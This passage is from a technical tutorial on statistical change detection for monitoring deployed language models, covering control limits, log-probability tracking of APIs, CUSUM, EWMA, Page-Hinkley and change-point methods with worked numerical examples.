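The Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 is a simpler approximation and gives almost the same chances, 0.45% and 0.11%. No whole-number limit gives exactly 0.135%, so the analyst has to choose a rate above or below it. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends calculating the actual false-alarm rate of the chosen limits in advance.

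A limit of 8 catches a rise in harmful compliance to 5% in 1.3 rounds on average, but it is slow to catch a doubling. It can't catch an improvement, because even a count of zero occurs in 13% of rounds when the model hasn't changed. The analyst would need about 660 probes per round for an unchanged model to produce a zero in only 0.135% of rounds.

As with the 50 coding tasks, the binomial formula overstates the variation if a few of the fixed probes account for nearly all the harmful answers. For limits this far above the mean, the true false-alarm rate is then lower than the calculated one, unless a shared cause, such as a safety filter that fails for an hour, affects many probes at once.

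The calculations so far assume that the 1% rate is known. If the analyst has to estimate it, the usual formula can produce far too many false alarms. In *Comparison of p control charts for low defective rate*, Hsiuying Wang (2009) found that the false-alarm probability for factory defects approached one as the true defect rate approached zero. A baseline with no events gives an estimated rate of zero and a sigma of zero, so the first event sets off an alarm. Wang's alternative adds 4.5 events and 9 trials to the baseline before calculating three-sigma limits. After 200 probes with no harmful answers, the upper limit is then 5.2% instead of zero. The adjustment kept the false-alarm probability below 4% with samples of 80 or 100, a large improvement but still far above the intended 0.27%. A longer baseline helps more. At a 1% rate, sixty rounds of 200 probes would contain about 120 harmful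 answers, enough to estimate the rate to within about 9% of its true value.

### Comparing a short window with the week before

An analyst who probes the model every hour can compare the last day with the week before it using a two-sample test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of readings came from the same distribution. If the readings are independent, the difference between the mean of the 24 recent readings and that of the 168 before them has a standard error of σ√(1/24 + 1/168), or about 0.22σ. A lasting shift of 1σ is about 4.6 standard errors once it fills the recent window, so a test with a threshold of three standard errors detects it about 94% of the time. A three-sigma threshold on a single reading would detect it about 2% of the time.

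Averaging makes brief events harder to detect. If one hourly reading jumps by five sigma, the z-score rule will almost certainly flag it, but the 24-hour mean moves by only 0.2 sigma, about one standard error. Neighbouring tests also share most of their readings, so false alarms tend to cluster.

The test can also miss slow drift because the reference week is a rolling baseline. The centres of the two windows are 96 hours apart, so the test measures only 96 hours of drift. If the score rises by 0.001 sigma an hour, the expected difference stays at 0.1 sigma, or 0.44 standard errors, for as long as the rise continues. After about four months, the score has moved by three sigma without making an alarm any more likely.

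Using windows of different lengths can help detect slow drift. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a production monitor at a large US retailer, in which a language model grades the relevance of search results and recommendations. Their drift module flags abrupt and gradual changes separately. A simple way to do this is to test today against last week, and last week against last month, although a slow enough drift will escape both tests.

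Comparing means doesn't reveal a change in spread. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), the standard industry tools for monitoring language models use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous scores and the Population Stability Index for categories. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions, so it can react to a change in spread, but it is weaker than a comparison of means at detecting a simple shift in the mean. With windows of 24 and 168 readings and a false-alarm probability of 0.27%, the gap has to reach about 40 percentage points to trigger an alarm, which corresponds to a shift of slightly more than one sigma.

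The Population Stability Index adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q) over the categories, where p and q are a category's shares in the two windows. Analysts commonly treat values below 0.1 as stable. If refusals double from 6% to 12%, the index is only 0.046, even though a doubling over thousands of probes could hardly be chance. The index measures the size of a change but does not account for the number of answers, so analysts can infer little about false alarms from a fixed cutoff.

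### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues applied a short-window test on a large scale in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (ICLR 2026). They send the single letter "x" as a probe and request only one token of output. They ignore which token comes back and record the log probabilities of the model's most likely first tokens. Some APIs return between 5 and 20 of these, including 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

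The log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request in a batch with other people's. The test therefore compares averages. For each token i, the researchers average its log probability over the samples in each of two periods, a₁ and a₂. If a token is missing from one sample's list, they give it the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all n tokens seen:

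S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

For example, if three tokens have differences of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, S is 0.3. The logarithms are natural, so an S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. To judge significance, the researchers shuffle the samples between the two periods many times and count how often the shuffled data give an S at least as large as the real one.

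The method was tested on 290 versions of five open models, altered by fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights or removing some weights. One rival method compared accuracy on 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other, Model Equality Testing, compared the text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts. Detection was scored by AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

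| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so log-probability tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower price. It was also better at finding very small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less per step.

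In the live study of 189 endpoints, the researchers calculated S every hour from two adjacent windows of 24 samples, then applied a z-score rule to S. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0, which filtered out small shifts, and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. They calculated the mean and standard deviation over a window of 100 values.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years tracked |
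|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The counts are too small for a fine ranking. If changes occur at random times, nine changes in 4.1 years are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 4 a year, and no changes in 6.9 years with a rate of up to about 0.4 a year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, but they also seem to have made up most of the sample.

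No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

### Why twelve standard deviations

A limit of 12 would be far stricter than needed if the noise were normal. The study covered 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly tests. With normal noise, a limit of five standard deviations would produce about 0.1 false alarms in that many tests. The researchers said they used a relative limit to avoid false positives on endpoints with high variance, and their choice of 12 suggests that S often rose far higher than normal noise would make likely.

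The way the rule estimates spread may be part of the explanation. Neighbouring values of S come from almost the same 48 samples, so they move together, and 100 hours contain only about two separate pairs of windows. A standard deviation from such a short stretch will tend to understate how much S varies over months. Without an assumption about the shape of the noise, the chance of a value 12 standard deviations above the mean could be as large as 1 in 145, by Cantelli's inequality. Measuring the real false-alarm rate requires null runs, and the live study had no endpoint that was known to be unchanged.

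An analyst who copies the rule should also leave the most recent day or two out of the running mean and standard deviation. After a sudden change, S climbs for 24 hours as new samples fill the recent window. If the running mean and standard deviation include that climb, they rise too. Even in a series with no noise, S would then be only about 3.5 standard deviations above the running mean at its peak. The server fault masked itself in the same way in the ten baseline rounds.

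The strict limits also make the method much less sensitive than it was in the laboratory, where it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. A change that leaves S at 0.8 goes unreported, no matter how steady the endpoint is. A gradual change also goes unreported. If a provider's rollout moved the log probabilities by 3 units over a week, token probabilities would change by a factor of 20, but windows one day apart would differ by only 0.43. A fault like Anthropic's misrouting bug, which at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, would affect an hourly probe about once every five days, and the 24-hour average would dilute it further. The method also can't detect a change that begins after the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

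In their follow-up on token-efficient detection, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the high limit with a requirement that the change last. The method works without log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can make it choose the same one every time. They found these prompts by sending short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that gave different answers. They sampled up to five prompts three times a day on 53 endpoints for 23 days and compared the token frequencies with a reference of 50 samples, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

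With only three samples and two exactly tied tokens, all the samples agree by chance a quarter of the time, which gives a distance of 0.5 on that prompt even if the model hasn't changed. The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. One of them matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, according to which the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one on 29 January. Because a change must persist to be counted, even a complete model swap takes four days to confirm.

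## Cumulative-sum detectors: adding up small departures

Chauvin and colleagues counted a change on their 53 endpoints only if it lasted four days. A rule like this uses several readings, but it gives a reading just over the threshold the same weight as one far over it. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the departures themselves, so a large shift sets off the alarm sooner than a small one. The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) presents Page's 1954 proposal as an improvement on Shewhart's charts, which don't use past readings. According to the tutorial, both men wanted schemes that were easy to run and worked well, and neither aimed to prove that his was optimal.

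### Page's recursion

Suppose the readings are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the mean is μ₀ before the change and μ₁ after it. The likelihood ratio of a reading x is its probability density under the new mean divided by its density under the old one. The logarithm of this ratio is

s = [(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²] / (2σ²)

With z = (x − μ₀)/σ for the reading and δ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ for the shift, both in units of sigma, this simplifies to

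s = δ × (z − δ/2)

The refusal series has a baseline of 6% and a sigma of one percentage point, so δ is 1 if the analyst wants to catch a rise to 7%. A reading of 7.2% has a z of 1.2 and an s of 0.7, which makes it e^0.7, or about 2, times as likely at the new level as at the old one. A reading of 6.5%, halfway between the levels, is equally likely at both, so its s is zero.

For independent readings the logarithms add, so the total of s over a stretch of days measures the evidence that the whole stretch came from the new level. Dividing by the constant δ changes only the scale and leaves z − k, where k is δ/2, half the shift to be caught. This gives Page's rule, which starts from S(0) = 0:

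S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

While the model stays the same, z averages zero, so each reading lowers the sum by the allowance k on average, except when the floor at zero limits the drop. After a shift of δ, each reading raises the sum by δ − k on average.

Without the reset at zero, the sum would keep falling while the model was stable. With k = 0.5, it would be about −50 after 100 unchanged days. If the model then shifted by one sigma, the sum would rise by half a point a day and take about 110 days to reach 5, compared with about ten days with the reset.

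The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives the reset from a test that Page applied repeatedly. After each reading, the test accepts the old level, accepts the new level or continues to another reading. It restarts whenever it accepts the old level. The chapter also gives an equivalent form, in which the analyst lets the sum run without resets and subtracts its lowest value so far. In both forms, S(t) is the strongest evidence for a change across all possible starting days up to today, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the starting day.

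This sum detects only rises. To detect falls as well, the analyst runs a second sum with the sign of z reversed and treats an alarm from either sum as a detection.

### Fifteen readings by hand

In this invented example, the model refuses 6% of probes on average for the first five days and 7% from day 6 onward. The analyst uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | Refusal rate | z | z − 0.5 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
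| 1 | 6.4% | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.3% | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5.8% | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.2% | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.6% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 6.3% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 7.9% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 7.0% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 6.1% | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| 11 | 8.2% | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 6.6% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 13 | 7.2% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
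| 14 | 6.8% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.2 (alarm) |
| 15 | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.2 |

The alarm comes on day 14, at the ninth reading at the new level, which is an ordinary 6.8%. Three-sigma limits would have raised no alarm, because the highest reading is 8.2% and their upper limit is 9%. The sum for falls is 0.2 on day 2 and zero on every other day.

The sum also gives an estimate of the new level. Dividing 5.2 by nine, the number of readings since the sum was last zero, and adding back the allowance gives 1.08 sigma, or a refusal rate of 7.1%. This is the average of those nine readings.

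*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies the same formula to the simulated series in which three-sigma limits missed a rise of about 1.3 sigma. The cumulative sum raises an alarm on the fifth reading after the rise. But it was last at zero six readings before the rise, so the estimate includes readings from before the change and is 55.2, when the true mean was about 56.5. The last zero therefore shows only roughly when the change happened. Change-point methods estimate the date more carefully.

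### Run lengths and Siegmund's approximation

The table compares the chapter's run lengths for a two-sided cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) with the earlier run lengths for three-sigma limits.

| Shift | Three-sigma limits | Cumulative sum | Cumulative sum with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
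| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts faster than a test on single readings because the shift adds up over successive readings while the noise partly cancels. In a single reading, a one-sigma shift is the same size as the noise. Over ten readings, the shift adds ten sigma to the total, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only √10, or about 3.2, sigma. A three-sigma shift is already large relative to the noise in one reading, so summing helps little, and the allowance and higher threshold make the cumulative sum slightly slower. Engineers often run both tests for this reason.

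In the head-start version, the analyst starts the sums at h/2 instead of zero. This is useful when restarting the detector after a supposed repair, because the fault may still be there. If the fault is gone, the sums usually fall back towards zero and the head start does little harm.

David Siegmund's approximation lets an analyst calculate run lengths for other settings without special software. For a one-sided sum and an unchanged model, it is

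run length ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166

The added 1.166 accounts for the sum moving in jumps and usually overshooting its boundaries. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, b and 2kb are both 6.166. Since e^6.166 is 476.3, the run length is (476.3 − 6.2 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 readings.

Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, also gives a rule for combining two sums: the reciprocal of the combined run length equals the sum of the reciprocals of the separate run lengths. With two equal sums, the run length halves to 469, within 1% of the published 465. Replacing k in the formula with k − δ gives the delay after a shift of δ. For a one-sigma shift, this is 10.3 readings, compared with the published 10.4. When δ equals k, the formula becomes 0/0, and its limit is b², or 38.0, which matches the published figure for a half-sigma shift.

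The next figures, also from Siegmund's formula, show what a higher threshold costs when k is 0.5.

| h | Two-sided run length, no change | Delay after a 1-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 169 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 469 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 1,286 | 12.3 |

Each extra unit of h makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds only two readings to the delay. With limits on single readings, the same reduction in false alarms adds much more delay. A cumulative sum with h = 8.5 gives false alarms about as rarely as four-sigma limits, but catches a one-sigma shift in 17 readings on average instead of 741.

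The analyst also has to choose k. For large h, the run length grows roughly as e^(2kh) and the delay is roughly h/(δ − k). Eliminating h gives

delay ≈ ln(run length) / [2k(δ − k)]

The denominator is largest when k = δ/2, the value the likelihood ratio gave. Bourazas adds that a smaller k suits smaller shifts but slows the response to large ones. With h adjusted each time to keep the two-sided run length at 469, Siegmund's formula gives these delays.

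| k | h | 0.5 sigma | 1 sigma | 2 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 31 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 38 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 2.6 | 77 | 14 | 3.3 |

A poor choice of k does little harm unless the true shift is much smaller than the analyst assumed. Setting k from the smallest change that would matter is therefore safer than setting it from the change that seems most likely.

### The optimality result and its conditions

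Among detectors whose average run length without a change is at least some value γ, Page's rule has the shortest worst-case average delay. The worst case covers every possible date of the change and the least helpful readings that could have come before it. Lorden (1971) compared detectors by this measure in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits him with the first optimality proof of this kind, which holds in the limit as γ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the rule is exactly optimal at finite γ too, and *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) restates his result. For Page's rule, the least helpful history is one that leaves the sum at zero just before the change. The published delays without a head start assume this, so they are already worst-case figures.

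Lorden's limiting delay is ln γ / D, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading taken after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations in a normal mean, D is δ²/2. For a one-sided run length of γ = 938 and a one-sigma shift, the formula gives 6.84/0.5, or 13.7 readings, but the actual delay is 10.3. The formula describes how the delay grows when γ is very large, and a detector can have a shorter delay at the run lengths an analyst would use.

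Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) states the usual conditions: the readings are independent, and they come from one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. Language model monitoring meets none of these conditions exactly. Errors in neighbouring readings may be correlated, and the analyst has only an estimate of the baseline and doesn't know how large the shift will be.

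Errors in the baseline are the most obvious problem, because the sum adds the same error at every step. If a mean calculated from 16 readings is too low by its standard error (a quarter of a sigma), Siegmund's formula gives a two-sided run length of about 140 instead of 469. If the mean is right but the estimate of sigma is 10% too low, the run length is about 195. An analyst with only ten or twenty baseline readings should not expect the published run length of 465.

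Lorden's criterion also treats all false alarms alike, however close to the change they come. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, object to this with the example of a car engine that makes a noise, loses power and seizes an hour later. If the change is defined as the moment the engine seizes, an alarm shortly beforehand counts as false but is very useful to the driver. They therefore penalise early alarms more the earlier they come. With this penalty, the best amount to add at each step is roughly the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends on how soon a change is likely to come. An analyst watching a gradual rollout might also find a slightly early alarm useful. When a provider replaces a model overnight, there is usually nothing to detect beforehand, so Lorden's criterion works well enough.

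### The exponentially weighted moving average

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also carries past readings forward, but it fades them out gradually. Each new value is

E(t) = λz(t) + (1 − λ)E(t−1)

With λ = 0.2, today's reading has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. Once the average has run for a while, the alarm limits are ±L√(λ/(2 − λ)) sigma. For L = 2.938, that is ±0.98 sigma, or refusal rates of 5.0% and 7.0%.

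On the fifteen readings above, the average reaches 0.94 on day 11, falls back, and crosses the limit at 1.03 on day 15, one day after the cumulative sum. In the textbook's simulated series, the average is two readings faster than the cumulative sum, but over many series the two are almost equally fast. With the run length also at 465, the average takes 40 readings to detect a shift of half a sigma, 10.4 for one sigma and 3.7 for two.

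The moving average is easier to read on a plot because its value estimates the current level. On day 15 it corresponds to a refusal rate of 7.0%. Its weakness is that it never resets. If the refusal rate rises after a run of low readings has left the average near its lower limit, the average first has to climb back to the middle. The cumulative sum for rises avoids this delay because it never falls below zero.

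Baseline errors also affect the moving average. One remedy in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* is to resample the baseline data many times and widen the limits until the run length reaches its target in 90% of cases. In an example with 100 baseline readings, this raised L from 2.938 to 3.384.

Both methods can also detect a change in spread if the analyst gives them a score that grows with the size of a departure in either direction. The textbook uses (√|z| − 0.822)/0.349, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one while the model is unchanged. A cumulative sum of this score, with k = 0.25 and h = 6, has a run length of 251. It detects a 50% increase in sigma in 19 readings on average, compared with 103 for limits on single values of the same score. A shift in the mean also raises this score, so the analyst needs to run the ordinary sum alongside it to distinguish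 a change in spread from a change in mean.

### Page-Hinkley and the mean that moves

The Page-Hinkley test needs no baseline. It measures each reading x(t) against x̄(t), the mean of all the readings so far, and subtracts a slack d:

U(t) = U(t−1) + x(t) − x̄(t) − d, with an alarm when U(t) minus its lowest value so far exceeds a threshold

This is Page's rule in the form without resets, except that the reference moves. The moving reference is convenient for a new series, but after a shift the running mean begins to move toward the new level. Suppose the series has n readings at the old level and then shifts by one sigma. After j readings at the new level, the running mean has moved j/(n + j) of the way there, so the gap between the new level and the running mean has shrunk to n/(n + j) sigma. With a slack of half a sigma, the sum stops rising once j reaches n.

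Ignoring noise, a cumulative sum with a fixed baseline and k = 0.5 reaches 5 after ten readings at the new level. With the same settings, Page-Hinkley takes 12 readings if 100 readings came before the change, and 19 if 30 did. With only 20 earlier readings, the sum peaks at 3.6 and then falls, so the test never raises an alarm unless noise pushes the sum up to 5, even though the change is permanent. The test is therefore weakest early in a series, when the analyst is most likely to lack a baseline. The problem is smaller for a ramp, because a running mean that weights all readings equally falls increasingly far behind it.

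Software implementations add their own variations. The *PageHinkley* detector in CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, multiplies the previous sum by 0.9999 at each step, waits for 30 readings, and defaults to a slack of 0.005 and a threshold of 50. In its documentation's example, the data are random zeros and ones until reading 999, when they change to random whole numbers from 4 to 7. The detector raises an alarm at reading 1014 and another at 1685, although nothing changed near 1685. The later readings have a standard deviation of 1.1, and the slack is less than half a percent of that. Such a small slack barely lowers the sum at each step, so the sum probably reached 50 by chance.

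These defaults are in the units of the data. If an analyst recorded a refusal rate as a fraction and it doubled from 0.06 to 0.12, the sum would gain at most 0.055 per reading and need more than 900 readings to reach 50. It is better to divide the scores by sigma first and choose the slack and threshold on that scale.

### A wrong likelihood model

So far the readings have been single numbers with a roughly normal distribution. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, by Igor Itkin, shows what can happen when the statistical model behind the sum fits the data poorly. Each series covers a single answer, with one reading per token, and the change point is the first token that a human annotator marked as hallucinated. The test data are 2,700 answers from the RAGTruth collection, 943 of which contain at least one hallucination. Each reading consists of 33 numbers, including text statistics,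 the token's log probability and scores for whether the source text supports the claim.

Itkin built one cumulative sum directly from Page's formula. He fitted a normal distribution to each of the 33 features, treated the features as independent, and summed the log-likelihood ratios. For the learned version, he trained a recurrent neural network, which reads the tokens in order, to estimate the probability that the current token is hallucinated. He converted this probability to log-odds, subtracted an allowance midway between the averages for faithful and hallucinated tokens, and summed the results with the usual reset at zero. He also tested two classifiers that judge tokens one at a time. He set the thresholds so that false alarms averaged one per 100 faithful tokens.

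| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, normal model | about 41 tokens | not reported |
| Logistic regression, token by token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, token by token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Cumulative sum, recurrent network | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

With the wrong likelihood model, the cumulative sum detected changes more slowly than a simple classifier that did not accumulate scores. Itkin found that extra features made the cumulative sum worse because each one added modelling error. Most of the learned version's advantage came from better scoring of individual tokens. Replacing logistic regression with boosted trees cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating the trees' scores cut it by another 4.5. The remaining difference between the trees and the recurrent network was within the noise.

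The 11.5-token delay makes the learned detector look better than it is, because the detector caught fewer than a quarter of the onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer, the detectors' average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens.

He compares these delays with Lorden's formula. He estimates D at 3.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural), which gives a lower bound of ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. This bound is less certain than the measured delays because the formula holds for very long run lengths, and 100 is short. Itkin's estimate of D also relies on the same normal model that failed as a detector, though another method gave 2.8 nats and a bound of 1.6 tokens. As he points out, the features of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the true minimum is probably higher.

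The learned score explains much of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens. It provides only 0.78 nats per token, and at that rate the formula gives 5.9 tokens. Rescaling the score doesn't help, because it changes the signal and the noise in the same proportion. Cooper and Meyn reach a similar result for cumulative sums in general. In their approximation, evidence builds up more slowly when the increment differs from the true log-likelihood ratio, and the delay rises in proportion.

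Only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats in Itkin's features come from a shift in their means. The rest comes mainly from changes in their spread and shape, which a sum built to detect a shift in the mean can't use. The analyst has to choose an increment that fits the kind of change, and adding up more readings won't make up for a poor choice.

Modelling is much easier when a monitor produces one score per round, and for rare behaviours the correct increment is simple to calculate. In the earlier example, each round has 200 harmful requests and the compliance rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Each harmful answer adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, to the log-likelihood ratio, and each safe answer adds ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.0102. The increment for a round with c harmful answers is therefore 0.703c − 2.03, so the sum rises when c is three or more.

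With the threshold at 6.9, a test that begins in any given round crosses it by chance with probability at most e^(−6.9), about 1 in 990. By Lorden's argument, the average run length is therefore at least about 990 rounds. Once the rate has doubled, the sum gains 0.78 per round on average, so the alarm should come after nine or ten rounds. The limit of 8 harmful answers in a single round has about the same run length but takes 20 rounds to detect the doubling.

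Modelling these counts as normal would move the break-even point only slightly, from 2.9 harmful answers to 3.0. But it would make the run length look several times longer than it is, for the same reason as with limits on single counts.

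## Change-point detectors: finding when the level moved

A change-point detector searches a stretch of the series for the date that best divides it into two levels. It estimates both levels from the readings, so it needs no baseline mean. A cumulative sum does need one, and the last time it was at zero gives only a rough date for the change.

### The gain from one division

The cost of a stretch is the sum of its readings' squared distances from their mean, with each distance measured in units of sigma. Splitting the stretch in two lowers the total cost because each part is fitted better by its own mean. The gain is the size of this drop.

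Let the two parts have n₁ and n₂ readings and means that differ by d sigma. The overall mean lies n₂d/(n₁ + n₂) from the first part's mean and n₁d/(n₁ + n₂) from the second's. Switching to separate means removes n₁ times the square of the first distance and n₂ times the square of the second, which add up to

gain = n₁n₂d²/(n₁ + n₂)

*Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) derives the same quantity from the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the data are under a model with one change and under a model with none. For independent, normally distributed readings, the gain is twice the logarithm of this ratio.

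The fifteen refusal rates from the cumulative-sum example rise from 6% to 7% after day 5. The division after day 5 has the largest gain of the 14 possible divisions, so the method finds the right date. The first five readings average 6.16% and the last ten 7.12%, so d is 0.96 and the gain is 5 × 10 × 0.96²/15, or 3.1.

A common rule accepts a division only if its gain exceeds a penalty of 2 ln n, which is 5.4 for 15 readings. This rule finds no change here, although the cumulative sum raised an alarm on day 14. The cumulative sum assumed a 6% baseline, while the segmentation had to estimate the baseline from only five readings. If the record also included 60 earlier readings averaging 6.0%, the gain at the same date would be 10.6 and the penalty would be 8.6, so the rule would accept the division.

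The table shows how many readings at the new level are needed for the gain to exceed 2 ln n, ignoring noise. With noise, that many readings would let the detector find the change about half the time.

| Shift | 60 readings before the change | 200 readings before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 3 | 3 |
| 1 sigma | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 sigma | 149 | 58 |

A long history matters most for small shifts. With only 30 readings before a half-sigma shift, the gain can't exceed n₁d², or 7.5, however long the analyst waits, so it never reaches the penalty.

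### Why an unknown date needs a stricter threshold

If a provider announces an update for day 6, the analyst can test that date alone. If nothing changed, the gain at a fixed date follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the largest gain is much more likely to detect a change that didn't happen. In an unchanged series of 100 readings, the largest of the 99 gains exceeds 3.84 more than a third of the time.

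The penalty of 2 ln n comes from a bound. The chance that at least one of the n − 1 gains exceeds a threshold is at most n − 1 times the chance that a single gain does. With a threshold of 2 ln n, this bound falls slowly towards zero as the series grows, and for 100 readings it is still 24%. The real chance is lower, at roughly 5%, because gains at neighbouring dates come from almost the same readings and tend to rise and fall together.

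Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz find it simplest to set the threshold by simulating many unchanged series of the same length. The theoretical limiting distribution gives thresholds about twice as high as necessary. In theory, the threshold needed when the date of the change is unknown grows very slowly with the length of the series. According to *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (2020), the square root of the gain has to exceed about √(2 ln ln n) in very long series, where n is the number of readings. This value rises only from 1.9 at 365 readings to 2.1 at 10,000, but these limiting values are too low to use as thresholds in practice.

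Long records have the opposite problem, because even a trivial shift passes the penalty. A shift of 0.09 sigma halfway through 10,000 hourly readings is enough. The analyst therefore also needs a tolerance, which sets in advance the smallest change that matters. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a tolerance with change-point detection for a sequence of model versions. Its definition of a behavioural shift requires the score to move by more than a preset amount from one version to the next, and change-point detection can suggest which versions to examine.

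### How far to trust the date and the size

Moving the division m readings away from the true date puts m readings on the wrong side. For a shift of d sigma, this lowers the log-likelihood by md²/2 on average, but noise in those readings moves it up or down by about d√m. The two are equal when m is 4/d², so dates within about four readings of the truth are hard to tell apart after a one-sigma shift, and dates within about 16 readings after a half-sigma shift. In a long series, the estimated date is exactly right about 64% of the time for a two-sigma shift, 28% for one sigma and 9% for half a sigma. For a series of n readings, *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (2018) gives an error bound proportional to (ln n)/d², which depends on the shift in the same way.

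Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show by simulation that more history makes a change easier to detect but hardly improves the estimate of its date, because the readings closest to the change carry most of the information about when it happened. So when an analyst compares a step with a provider's changelog, a one-sigma step dated to 12 May is compatible with an update on 9 May. Probing more often around a suspected change would help date it, but only if the analyst is already monitoring the model at that time.

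The estimated size of a detected shift is usually too large. Analysts estimate it only after the gain has passed the threshold, which is more likely when noise has exaggerated the difference. The search also picks the date at which the difference looks most convincing. In one of Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations, the mean moved by half a sigma in the middle of 100 readings. The test had about a 50% chance of detecting this, and the average estimate was about 0.8 sigma, which is 62% too high. With 400 readings, the excess fell to 7.4%. Estimating the shift from a second set of probes, run after the alarm, avoids this bias, as Kaplan's new questions did.

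False change points also tend to fall near the beginning or end of the record. Gains in the middle are strongly correlated with one another, but gains near the ends vary more independently, so they have more chances to be extreme. This is awkward for a live monitor, because the analyst most wants to find changes in the last few days.

### Several changes in one record

A fault that someone later repairs leaves two change points, one when it begins and one when it ends. The general method chooses the number of divisions and their dates to minimise

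total cost = sum of the costs of the stretches + penalty × number of divisions

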